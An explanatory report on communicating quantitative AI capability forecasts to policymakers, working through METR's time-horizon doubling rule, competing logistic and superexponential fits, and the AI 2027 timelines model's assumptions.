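# Communicating quantitative AI trend forecasts to policymakers: formulas and rules of thumb

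## Trend forecasts, their two forms and their readers

A trend forecast is a prediction of a measured quantity's future value, made by extending its past trend. Governments have long used such forecasts for population, prices and epidemics. In artificial intelligence, the quantity may be a test score, the computing power used in training, or the length of task that a system can finish. These forecasts reach ministers, legislators and their staff in two main forms. A formula is a mathematical model with variables, equations and parameters (numbers that someone must estimate or choose, such as a growth rate). A rule of thumb is a short statement that a reader can apply without the model, such as "it doubles every seven months".

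### One forecast, four ways

The best-known example in AI comes from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley. METR defines a model's "time horizon" as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) found that the time horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

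Let q0 be the value of a quantity today, t the number of months from now and T the doubling time in months. Steady doubling then means

q(t) = q0 · 2^(t/T)

With T = 7, the quantity is twice its present value after seven months, four times after fourteen and eight times after twenty-one. Taking logarithms turns the curve into a straight line, log q(t) = log q0 + t · (log 2)/T, so forecasters draw such trends on a logarithmic axis. Kwa and colleagues estimated T by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of each model's time horizon against its release date.

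The same forecast can take the form of a growth rate r, the percentage by which the quantity grows in a fixed period. Setting (1 + r)^T = 2 and solving for T gives

T = ln 2 / ln(1 + r)

and, in the other direction, r = 2^(1/T) − 1. A seven-month doubling time gives 2^(1/7) = 1.104, or growth of about 10% a month, and 2^(12/7) = 3.28, or about 3.3 times a year. (3.3 times as large is an increase of about 230%, which is an easy slip to make in a briefing.) Many people know a shortcut from compound interest: divide 70 by the percentage growth rate. It works tolerably for the monthly figure, 70/10.4 = 6.7 months. For the yearly figure it gives less than four months, which is badly wrong, because the shortcut holds only for small rates.

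The quantity reaches a chosen threshold q* after a time t = T · log2(q*/q0). Kwa and colleagues chose 167 hours, about one month of human work. OpenAI's o3 model, released in April 2025, had a time horizon of about 110 minutes. The threshold is 91 times that, or 6.5 doublings. At 207 days per doubling (the paper's exact figure), counting from o3's release gives December 2028. The paper's central estimate is mid-2029 because o3 is above the fitted line, which reaches the threshold later.

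Anyone can convert between these forms with q0, T and a calculator, but readers who don't have a calculator may respond to them quite differently, partly because of exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate how large an exponentially growing quantity will become.

### Three curves with one past

A doubling time is constant only if growth is exponential, meaning that the quantity grows in proportion to its size. In superexponential growth, each doubling takes less time than the one before. A logistic curve is S-shaped: q(t) = K / (1 + A · e^(−kt)), where K is the ceiling, A sets the starting value and k sets the speed. It looks exponential while q is far below K, climbs fastest when q is half of K (the inflection point) and then levels off.

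The table shows three invented quantities that all start at 1 and reach 16 after 28 months. The exponential one doubles every 7 months. The superexponential one takes 7.55 months to double the first time, and each later doubling takes 5% less time than the one before. The logistic one has a ceiling of 200 and initially doubles in about 6.8 months.

| Month | Logistic | Exponential | Superexponential |
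|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 7 | 2.0 | 2 | 1.9 |
| 14 | 4.1 | 4 | 3.7 |
| 21 | 8.2 | 8 | 7.6 |
| 28 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 42 | 53 | 64 | 82 |
| 56 | 120 | 256 | 526 |
| 70 | 172 | 1,024 | 4,540 |

Up to month 28, the other two curves stay within 7% of the exponential, a gap that ordinary measurement error would hide. By month 70, the highest value is 26 times the lowest. The superexponential formula gives infinity at 151 months, because its shrinking doubling times add up to a finite total (7.55/0.05). Hyperbolic growth, a standard kind of superexponential growth, also reaches infinity in a finite time. *Mathematics of Predicting Growth* (2015) gives a simple check for hyperbolic growth, which is whether the reciprocal, 1/q, falls in a straight line when plotted against time.

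Real data raise the same difficulty. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a logistic curve to METR's figures for 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025, and put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, which had already passed. A more complex model in the paper stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens. Kwa and colleagues had argued that the early part of any logistic curve looks very similar to an exponential, so without some sign of levelling off nobody can say whether or when a plateau will come. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that their models have more parameters than METR's and were tested only on the data used to fit them, and they regard continued exponential growth as plausible.

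METR kept adding points to its chart until May 2026. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the longer series and described the rise as exponential without challenging it. This is some evidence against an inflection in mid-2025, but it cannot rule out a later one.

### What a doubling time leaves out

"It doubles every seven months" omits at least five things: what is doubling, where it started, which period the forecaster fitted, how uncertain the figure is, and how long the trend is expected to hold.

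A doubling time is hard to interpret without knowing what is doubling. Kwa and colleagues also calculated time horizons at an 80% success rate. These doubled every 204 days, compared with 207 days for the 50% horizons, so the same rule of thumb covers both. But the 80% horizons are four to six times shorter, and a minister who hears only the doubling time cannot tell whether the forecast is about tasks AI completes half the time or four times in five. Equal multiples also do not necessarily mean equal progress. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard METR's 228 tasks are for AI systems and found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. They also point out that the time horizon is a statistical estimate, unlike the atmospheric carbon dioxide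 in the Keeling Curve, to which one commentator has compared it.

How much a doubling matters to policymakers depends on the starting value. GPT-2 had a time horizon of two seconds in 2019, and a doubling to four seconds did not matter to legislatures. A doubling from 110 minutes gives 220 minutes, which is most of a working afternoon.

Honest briefings can quote different doubling times because the estimate can change with the period fitted. Kwa and colleagues estimated 207 days using models from 2019 to 2025, and 172 days using models from 2023 onwards on a set of longer tasks. Their exploratory work with models from 2024 alone gave about three months, but they thought this estimate had too little support to extrapolate from.

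Uncertainty in the doubling time compounds over the forecast period. The 95% confidence interval around 207 days runs from 166 to 240 days, so both ends are within about 20% of the estimate. Over five years, the time horizon would grow by a factor of about 195 at the slow end of that interval and about 2,040 at the fast end.

A confidence interval on past data cannot show how long the trend will last. Kwa and colleagues give an 80% interval of mid-2028 to mid-2030 for when AI will be able to complete month-long software tasks. They warn that most of their uncertainty comes from future changes in the trend and the gap between test tasks and real work, which their sensitivity analysis leaves out.

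### What a formula can bury

A formula restores some of this because it has to include a starting value and a growth parameter, but its notation can hide other things, including how the numbers were chosen. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) projects AI capabilities to the end of 2030 with a simple formula, a straight line fitted to the logarithms of METR's 80% horizons. The fit uses only models with "gpt" in their names, which are 10 of the 32 available and exclude OpenAI's own o1 and o3. The chart discloses this by plotting all 32 models and marking the chosen ones in red, but a reader who sees only the fitted growth rate will not know that it comes from a selection.

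Forecasters also choose the shape of the curve. Kwa and colleagues preferred an exponential partly because it has only two parameters, and they expected more flexible curves to overfit their data on just twelve frontier models. That is a good statistical reason to use an exponential, but it isn't evidence that the underlying process is exponential. METR also fits a logistic function to each model's success rates to estimate its time horizon. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applies METR's method to a collection of mathematical problems, describes that function as a convenient form with no causal interpretation. When the study used exponential decay instead, the ranking of models hardly changed and the horizons stayed within the same order of magnitude. The shape therefore made little difference within the range of the data, but beyond that range it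 can produce the 26-fold difference shown in the table above.

Causes are the easiest thing to omit. METR's trend line has a single explanatory variable, the calendar. Ge and colleagues tried to do better with

h = γ1 · h_base · (1 + γ2 · h_reasoning)

where h is the time horizon, h_base the contribution of the underlying language model, h_reasoning the gain from training it to reason step by step, and γ1 and γ2 are parameters. In their preferred version each component follows its own logistic curve, with inflection points in November 2024 and June 2026. The forecast then depends on whether another advance as large as reasoning comes along. That is a question a minister can put to an expert, which is a real gain over a bare date. The price is a new assumption, that the two components multiply, which Ge and colleagues call critical and say still needs substantial validation.

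Their measures of fit show how a formula can look more decisive than it is. The simple logistic curve has a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. But they acknowledge that the comparison is unfair, because they chose the logistic curve to minimise that error, whereas METR minimised error in the logarithms.

### The readers

There is little direct evidence on what policymakers know about AI. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,028 elected officials from US counties, municipalities and townships, 524 in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and 504 in 2023, after it. Just over half (52% in the paper's summary, 54% in its results) did not feel adequately informed to make decisions about AI, and only 30% did. A third of the sample held graduate degrees, so a general lack of education does not explain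 the result. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74% between the two waves.

The officials rated themselves, and Hatz and colleagues did not test whether anyone could read a growth curve. The survey also left out state and federal politicians, and its answers predate most of the AI systems now in use.

*How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, a 2026 article in Transformer, quotes Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, on congressional staff who come to him knowing only that their boss "wants to do something on AI". AI companies, which have an interest in the rules, fill much of the gap with briefings. Congress once got technical advice from its own Office of Technology Assessment, which produced some 750 reports in 23 years before it was abolished in the 1990s. A team at the Government Accountability Office has taken on its mission and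 grown from 49 staff to more than 100, though one scholar interviewed by Transformer doesn't consider it a full replacement. Without such advice, a staffer who receives a doubling time depends on the forecaster to supply the information it leaves out.

Few Senate staff can check the forecasts against their own experience at work, either. According to NPR's *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* (2026), they are allowed to use three chat assistants, but the Senate's sergeant at arms has not authorised the more advanced tools that carry out tasks on their own, the kind of work that METR's time horizon measures. A committee spokesperson said the policy protects Senate data. *An aging Congress attempts to regulate AI without using it* (Otterbein, Solender and Kight, 2026) cites critics who think that politicians cannot grasp the pace of change without using AI. This is an opinion,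 though it may be right, and one of the critics in NPR's report heads a technology industry group. Some lawmakers have noticed the trend. Nguyen and Fithian name Senator Bernie Sanders among the advocates of a slowdown whom METR's chart helped to spur.

### Five tests of policy judgement

Policy judgement is what a decision-maker believes and chooses after receiving a forecast. Whether a format improves that judgement is too vague to answer as a single question, so this report splits it into five narrower tests.

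1. Understanding the numbers. A reader who learns that a two-hour time horizon doubles every seven months should be able to say roughly where it will stand after 28 months: 32 hours.
2. A realistic sense of uncertainty. If a reader gives many ranges with 80% confidence, about 80% of them should contain the outcome. Ranges that always contain it are too wide.
3. Reasonable updating. A reader starts from a prior, the belief held before seeing the forecast, and should move it as far as the evidence warrants. Under Bayes' rule, the new odds equal the old odds times the likelihood ratio. Take a legislator who gives a 20% chance (odds of 1 to 4) that AI will reach some threshold by 2030, and who thinks this forecast three times as likely to appear if it will as if it will not. The new odds are 3 to 4, about 43%. Staying at 20% is a failure, and so is leaping to 90%.
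4. A choice that fits the forecast. Under a seven-month doubling time, a law that takes three years to come into force will meet time horizons about 35 times as long as those its drafters knew. A legislator who believes the forecast and still writes a fixed technical limit, with no provision for review, has not acted on that belief. Two legislators with different values can choose differently and both pass.
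5. Trust that survives an error. One miss inside the stated range is no reason to drop a forecaster. Repeated misses outside it are.

A format can pass one test and fail another because the tests require different information. A doubling time makes mental arithmetic easy because it is a single number, but on its own it lacks the range or alternative curve that readers need to judge uncertainty. A date helps with planning, since a committee can schedule a review for 2028. It is also the form that events can most visibly prove wrong, and a reader who never saw a range cannot tell an ordinary miss from a flawed method. A formula should help trained readers update, because they can change one parameter and see how the result changes. Untrained readers may skip the equation, or defer to it because it looks rigorous, and so update too little or too much. Even a minister who understands a wide range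 perfectly can choose poorly by treating it as a reason to wait when waiting is harmful.

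## METR's time horizon: an AI trend told as a doubling time

METR's seven-month rule comes from two statistical fits. The first turns an AI model's passes and failures on a set of tasks into a single length of time. The second draws a trend line through those lengths by model release date. Most disputes about the rule concern one of these fits or the tasks used.

### From human working time to a trend line

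Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Identifying which of four files is a shell script takes a person three seconds, fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and making a tool for testing trading strategies run far faster takes eight hours. Researchers timed skilled professionals doing most of the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which keeps one very slow attempt from dominating. If no timed attempt succeeded, researchers estimated the length.

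Each AI model then attempts each task about eight times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a failure. METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the probability that the model succeeds, t is the task's length in human time, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The fit finds the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable. When t equals h, the fraction t/h is 1 and p is one half. Solving for other success rates gives

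h_p = h · (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

so the 80% horizon is h · (1/4)^(1/β). An imaginary model with h = 60 minutes and β = 1 has an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a one-in-five chance at a four-hour task.

The second fit is ln h = a + b · d, where d is the model's release date and a and b are the line's intercept and slope. The doubling time is ln 2 / b, which was 207 days for the leading models in the March 2025 paper. The first fit does not use release dates, so the steady growth is a finding and not a product of the method, as Nguyen and Fithian point out.

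A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, but it is easily misread as the time the AI works alone. The AI usually finishes several times faster than a person. The even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, and the chance on any one task can be much higher or lower. According to METR's web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always passed about a third of the tasks near its horizon, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

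"Human time" also means the time a task takes someone who is new to the work. When Kwa and colleagues gave outside contractors some real problems from METR's code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. At those ratios, a task that takes a contractor two hours would take a maintainer between 7 and 24 minutes.

Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the slope of the trend than in any single model's horizon. Tasks of the same length differ widely in difficulty, so an easier set of tasks would raise every model's horizon but leave the slope roughly unchanged. The slope also affects forecast dates more than the starting horizon does. Starting from OpenAI's o1 model, with a horizon of 39 minutes and a doubling time of 218 days, they project a one-month horizon after 4.8 years. Halving the starting horizon would delay that date by 0.6 years, while a doubling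 time twice as long would delay it by 4.8 years.

### Why the doubling time keeps changing

In January 2026, METR expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and published doubling times in days for three starting years, with 95% intervals where available (METR, 2026).

| Models released | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 (162–223) | 196 |
| From 2023 | 165 (129–211) | 131 (107–161) |
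| From 2024 | 109 | 89 |

The top row is the same partly because METR kept the old values for models from before 2023 instead of retesting them. In the other rows, the change of tasks alone shortened the doubling time by about a fifth. The time horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57% on the new tasks, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%. Lower values for earlier models and higher values for later ones make the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new set of tasks has a slightly different mix of difficulty and is better overall.

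Errors in the human times can have the same effect. Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a public set of software problems, and got a doubling time of about 70 days. The benchmark's task lengths came from annotators' guesses. The guesses for the easiest group came to about 4 minutes, but METR's contractors averaged 33 minutes on the four problems they tried. Guesses that are too low for easy tasks make weak models look weaker than they are, so later progress looks faster.

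The starting year affects the doubling time more than the choice of tasks does. One explanation is that progress sped up in 2024, when companies began to train models to reason step by step. Joel Becker, a co-author of the March 2025 paper, doubts that this is the main cause. In *Straight lines on graphs* (posted as joelbkr), he suggests that METR's tasks have come to resemble the ones companies train on, because both need cheap automatic marking. Some of the hardest tasks also let the AI check its score as it works. And with about 20 effective data points, chance alone could make the trend appear to speed up. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) had noted that all of METR's tasks were automatically scorable, which is where reinforcement learning (training by rewarding success) works best. If Becker is right, the fast doubling time applies to work a program can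 check but overstates the rate of progress on other work.

Doubling times of about four months come from recent periods. The 131 days in METR's table are 4.3 months. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) estimates 135 days for 2025, 185 for 2024 and 210 historically. By November 2026, at least one news report, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), had attributed a four-month doubling time to METR's original plot, which gave seven months.

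A recent period is more relevant to the next year or two, but it contains fewer models and may include a temporary speed-up. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, put the pace in early 2026 at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 110 days. It predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of spending on computing power.

### The edge of the task suite

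On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in the first fit. The software had been subtracting a penalty that grew with β², which made every curve too shallow (METR, 2026). For a strong model, a shallower curve reaches the 50% line at a longer task length, so removing the penalty cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on earlier ones. The trend barely changed, because a 20% cut is only about a third of one doubling. Over the two years after 2024, it would lengthen an 89-day doubling time by a few days.

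The same note describes a larger problem, which is that the estimate depends heavily on how it is calculated. After correcting the mistake, METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, then the top model. The estimate drops to 7 hours 11 minutes when counting only tasks whose contents are private, to 7 hours 38 minutes when allowing for errors in the human times, and to 5 hours 20 minutes when doing both. METR also recalculated the horizon as if the model had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, and it fell to 9 hours even though the model's record had improved.

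This odd result shows how weakly the data constrain the curve. No task in the set is longer than 30 hours, so there are few long tasks for a strong model to fail. The point where the curve crosses 50% then depends heavily on short, trivial tasks, where an occasional failure flattens the whole curve. The long tasks are also the least well measured. METR had human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and it thinks 80% of its estimated lengths are within a factor of four of the true values.

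A shallow curve also widens the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons. Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, a roughly tenfold gap, compared with four- to sixfold in the March 2025 paper. A briefing could accurately give either figure as the model's time horizon. METR thinks the method tends to overstate the 50% figure and understate the 80% one, so the true gap is probably smaller.

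METR's February 2026 progress report already described the enlarged task set as nearly saturated (METR, 2026). On 8 May METR added Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. This limit comes from the tasks and isn't evidence of whether AI progress slowed at that point. Above 16 hours, the chart can show that a model is strong but cannot reliably distinguish a 20-hour horizon from a 60-hour one, a difference of more than one and a half doublings.

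Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published a new update on 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but the models did worse on work that required judgement. METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

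Other evidence from that month is mixed. From August to October, METR examined data inside Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR found the company's own index of test scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The index covers tasks that are easy to check and is not a time horizon, and METR warned that it might overstate real improvement. Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

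In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data released by OpenAI and Google to argue that AI does far worse on real work than METR's chart implies. He writes that, at an 80% success rate, the horizon on OpenAI's internal research tasks grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolating the chart would predict. That series covers only four months, and Naam uses little of Anthropic's data because he thinks it isn't detailed enough. Still, both findings fit Becker's suspicion that progress is fastest where a program can grade the answer.

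### The plateau argument and the replies to it

Ge and colleagues argued in February 2026 that METR's data support a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. Much of this result comes from fitting their simple logistic curve by minimising the squared error in the horizon itself, not in its logarithm. A 10% error on a 160-minute horizon is 16 minutes, while a tenfold error on GPT-2's two-second horizon adds almost nothing to the total. The curve therefore describes the last few models, whose horizons rose almost linearly in minutes. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, which gives every doubling equal weight, including the early ones. The choice between the methods depends on how much the years 2019 to 2023 should count in a forecast for 2027, which no measure of fit can determine.

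Ge and colleagues also make a theoretical argument that doesn't depend on the simple curve. They prove that if capability is the product of several technologies, each following its own S-curve and arriving one after another, capability keeps climbing steeply until the last one passes its inflection point, then levels off. On this view, extending METR's straight line means assuming that breakthroughs on the scale of reasoning will keep arriving.

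METR has a statistical reason not to fit a logistic curve, in addition to the lack of any sign of slowing. METR explains on its web page that when the data cover only the left side of the S-shaped curve, small differences in the data can produce wildly different estimates of the ceiling.

The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* that the next model released landed well off Ge and colleagues' curve. A rough calculation supports him. A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at its inflection point. On METR's original tasks, o3 (April 2025) scored 94 minutes and GPT-5 (August 2025) scored 138, so a curve with its inflection point in June 2025 should level off between three and five hours. About two weeks after the paper appeared, METR added Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon is 12 hours even after the correction of March 2026. METR had also added Claude Opus 4.5 in December,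 at 289 minutes, but the paper's 15 models don't include it.

The margin is smaller than it looks because METR's lowest adjusted figures for Opus 4.6 are just over five hours, and the change of tasks makes the comparison less reliable. Even so, the simple curve now looks wrong. The more complex model is harder to rule out because it stays close to METR's line until July 2026. The continued exponential growth that METR reported in November is evidence against that model, at least for tasks a program can check.

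Alexander also argues that readers who have no theory of AI progress should fall back on Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that a process will go on for about as long as it already has. He dates the trend from 2019 and so expects about seven more years. Using a Pareto distribution, he puts the chance that it ends within two years at 22%. In this calculation, a trend that has lasted t years has an s/(t + s) chance of ending within the next s years, which here is 2/(7 + 2), or 2/9.

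The answer depends on when the trend began. A forecast that uses the faster doubling time should count from 2024. That trend is two years old, so the chance that it ends within another two years is 2/4, or 50%. Alexander also supports his case with forecasts of birth rates and solar power that predicted a levelling-off too early. These examples show that the mistake is common, but not how often a predicted plateau arrived on time.

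### The rule in three policy texts

Philip Fox wrote *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* because he had not found a basic, non-technical explainer for policymakers. He recommends the chart as the one indicator a busy policymaker should follow. He keeps most of METR's caveats: he explains human time and the 50% success rate, mentions the 80% version, warns that the latest points are noisy, and says that the tasks cover only software. He gives both doubling times, 7 months and about 3.5 months since 2024. He says much less about how neatly specified METR's tasks are, or about the newcomers who set the human times. The explainer is also advocacy, since Fox wants governments to watch the chart closely and believes that none is prepared for what it shows.

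Fox's forecast shows why forecasts should specify whether they count calendar hours or working hours. He writes that if the trend continues, AI will manage a week's work in 2028, a month's in 2029 and a year's in 2031. He doesn't show his calculation, but a seven-month doubling time starting from 12 hours gives exactly these years if a week is counted as 168 hours, a month as about 730 and a year as 8,760, including nights and weekends. METR counts a month of work as 167 hours. With working hours throughout, the same doubling time gives 2027, 2028 and 2030, so if it holds, a policymaker who plans by Fox's dates would be about a year late.

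*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues for the Institute for Progress, a think tank, keeps fewer caveats. It says that AI already beats people at much of software development and cybersecurity, and that its "capabilities" double every 7 months in software development and every 5 months in cybersecurity. The sentence omits the starting value, success rate, fitting period and range. It also uses "capabilities" for a narrower measure, the length of tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete at a fixed success rate. A reader could easily conclude that AI becomes twice as good at programming every seven months, which METR does not claim. The seven-month figure is also the slowest in METR's January table, so the sentence may understate the recent pace.

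The omission does limited damage here because Fist and colleagues chose measures that should have little downside even if fast automation of AI research never comes. Their case for more disclosure by AI companies would hold whether the doubling time was 5 months or 15. They also want to avoid slowing the spread of existing AI and to extend the American lead over China, so they may favor modest measures for those reasons too.

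In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei (2026) refers to "where the exponential is now" but gives no doubling time. His evidence is the scaling laws, which relate AI performance to computing power. They cannot be used to predict dates without an estimate of how fast computing power will grow. He writes that if the scaling laws hold for another year or two, the likely result is a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", while Congress can take several years to act. The forecast is conditional, but it gives readers no figure to check and no way to tell later whether the trend has slowed.

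Amodei runs Anthropic, which sells the technology he describes and gains when investors and customers believe it is progressing rapidly. The company published a legislative proposal alongside the essay and promised substantial money to support its proposals. Rules that a large developer can afford to follow may also burden smaller rivals more. But he asks for mandatory testing and a power to block unsafe models, both of which would apply to Anthropic's own releases.

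### Eighteen months in Illinois

Illinois' SB 315 is one of the laws that Amodei says Anthropic supported. The governor signed it in July 2026, and its audits start in 2028, about 18 months later. The table shows how the time horizon changes over that period, starting from 16 hours, the most that METR's tasks could reliably measure when the governor signed.

| Doubling time | Doublings in 18 months | Growth | Horizon at the end |
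|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 2.6 | 6 times | 95 hours |
| 4 months | 4.5 | 23 times | 360 hours |
| 89 days | 6.2 | 71 times | 1,140 hours |

In working time, the horizon would grow from two days to between two and a half weeks and seven months, depending on the doubling time used. All three doubling times come from the same chart, but the longest resulting horizon is twelve times the shortest. If Ge and colleagues' more complex model is right, the horizon will hardly grow at all.

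The first auditors will probably examine systems very different from the ones legislators had in mind, since even the row with the slowest growth gives a sixfold increase. A law that fixes a list of tests or a capability threshold when it is signed could be out of date before anyone applies it, so it needs a way to update the tests or threshold without a new act. Amodei groups SB 315 with transparency laws, which make developers disclose their safety procedures and report incidents. Those requirements should stay useful for longer, because the procedures can change as the models do.

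A time horizon 71 times as long does not make a model 71 times as dangerous. Harmful tasks can be short, and the damage also depends on who can use the model, what safeguards it has and how well potential targets defend themselves, none of which METR's tasks measure.

Time horizons are also a poor guide to usefulness. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks from 0 to 16 for "messiness", meaning features of real work such as unclear goals, scarce resources or a changing environment. The average was 3.2, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Success rates fell by about 8 percentage points for each extra point of messiness. They rose about as fast over time on the messier half of the tasks as on the cleaner half, which is some reason to expect the trend to carry over to real work. However, no task scored above 8.

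## The AI 2027 timelines model: a forecast told as a formula

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent during 2027. Almost a million people visited the website within a few weeks. The group also published a simulation to show why they thought the dates plausible. METR's doubling time is one of the simulation's inputs, but the result often depends more on an assumption about how that doubling time will change.

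The model in *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) predicts when the leading AI company will have a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, only much faster and more cheaply. With 5% of its computing power, the company could run 30 times as many copies of the system as it has human research engineers, each working 30 times as fast as the best of them. The predicted dates assume that no catastrophe or serious supply disruption occurs and that neither governments nor companies deliberately slow AI down.

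### From a time horizon to a date

The simpler of the model's two methods extends METR's trend in time horizons at an 80% success rate. The table gives each forecaster's median for the main inputs, with 80% intervals in brackets.

| Input | Lifland | Jurkovic |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon in March 2025 | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Time horizon a superhuman coder needs | 10 years (1 month to 1,200 years) | 1.5 months (16 to 4,000 hours) |
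| Doubling time | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) |
| Chance of exponential growth | 45% | 50% |
| Chance of superexponential growth | 45% | 40% |
| Chance of slower-than-exponential growth | 10% | 10% |
| Extra time to become fast and cheap enough | 4 months (0.5 to 30) | 4 months (0.5 to 30) |
| Lead of companies' internal models over public ones | 1.2 months (0.25 to 6) | 1.2 months (0.25 to 6) |
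| Speed-up of algorithmic progress once the coder exists | 8.5 times (2.5 to 40) | 5.5 times (2 to 20) |

Most of these numbers are judgements. For the doubling time, Lifland and Jurkovic weighed METR's estimate of seven months for 2019 to 2025 against 3.5 months from 2024 onwards and 2.5 months on SWE-bench Verified. The two shorter estimates have much weaker support. Lifland thinks a superhuman coder must handle real tasks that take top engineers about six months, but he raised the threshold to ten years because METR's tasks are tidier than real work and the people METR timed were slower than top engineers.

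The model uses working time, with 2,000 hours to a year. Going from 15 minutes to Lifland's ten years takes 16.3 doublings, and going to Jurkovic's 1.5 months takes 10. At a constant 4.5 months per doubling, that is 73 months for Lifland and 45 for Jurkovic.

Lifland and Jurkovic then assume that AI will speed up AI research. They attribute half of progress to better algorithms and half to more computing power, and assume that only the algorithmic half speeds up. With Lifland's medians, algorithmic progress runs at 1.1 times its 2024 rate at the start and 8.5 times at the end. The program adds up progress day by day and stops when the total reaches the required number of months. In the April 2025 version, Lifland's 77 months of progress (73 plus 4 for speed and cost) take about 40 calendar months. Because of this speedup, even the "exponential" case is superexponential in calendar time.

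Each run draws a random value for each uncertain input from its range, and thousands of runs give a spread of dates. Lifland's median for this method was August 2027, with an 80% interval from October 2025 to 2039.

Lifland gives more weight to the other method, which he and Jurkovic call "benchmarks and gaps". It starts from the date when AI matches the best humans on RE-Bench, a METR test of AI research engineering, and adds time for each ability AI still lacks. Lifland allowed 18 months of progress for longer tasks and 24.5 months for six other gaps, such as coping with large codebases and working without feedback. Forecasters from the company FutureSearch used the same method but allowed 62 months for those six gaps. Their median was 2032, while Lifland's was December 2028.

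*Superhuman coding in AI 2027: not so fast* points out that a forecast made inside a framework can also miss whatever the framework leaves out. Lifland, Jurkovic and the FutureSearch group allowed for this by moving their overall medians later than their models' results, to 2030, 2028 and 2033 respectively. The year in the scenario's title, 2027, was the most likely single year in some of these distributions, but it was earlier than all three overall medians.

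### Forty-five months from any starting value

Lifland and Jurkovic define superexponential growth in one line of a table: each successive doubling takes 10% less time. If the first takes 4.5 months, the next takes 4.05, then 3.65, then 3.28. The time for n doublings is a geometric series:

t(n) = T0 · (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^(n−1)) = T0 · (1 − 0.9^n) / 0.1

As n grows, 0.9^n shrinks towards zero and the total time approaches T0/0.1, or ten times the length of the first doubling. With T0 = 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months. If the first doubling starts in March 2025, the time horizon becomes infinite in December 2028, even without any speed-up from AI research.

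The starting time horizon does not appear in that limit. The threshold also matters little, as the next table shows for a start of 15 minutes. The table leaves out the research speed-up and the allowance for speed and cost.

| Time horizon needed | Doublings | Exponential | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 9.3 | 42 months | 28 months |
| 10 years | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 1,200 years | 23.2 | 104 months | 41 months |
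| Infinite | no limit | never | 45 months |

Lifland's interval for the threshold, which is how long a superhuman coder's tasks must be, runs from one month to 1,200 years. If growth is exponential, the forecast is extremely uncertain and the threshold is the right thing to argue about, because the interval covers more than five years of dates. The threshold matters much less if growth is superexponential, because the same interval then covers only 13 months.

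The 10% reduction affects the forecast more than the threshold does. If each doubling took 5% less time than the one before, AI would reach the ten-year threshold after 51 months instead of 37, a larger change than the whole 15,000-fold range of thresholds produces. At 15%, AI would reach it after 28 months. Yet the April 2025 model came with no interval for the 10% and no explanation for choosing it.

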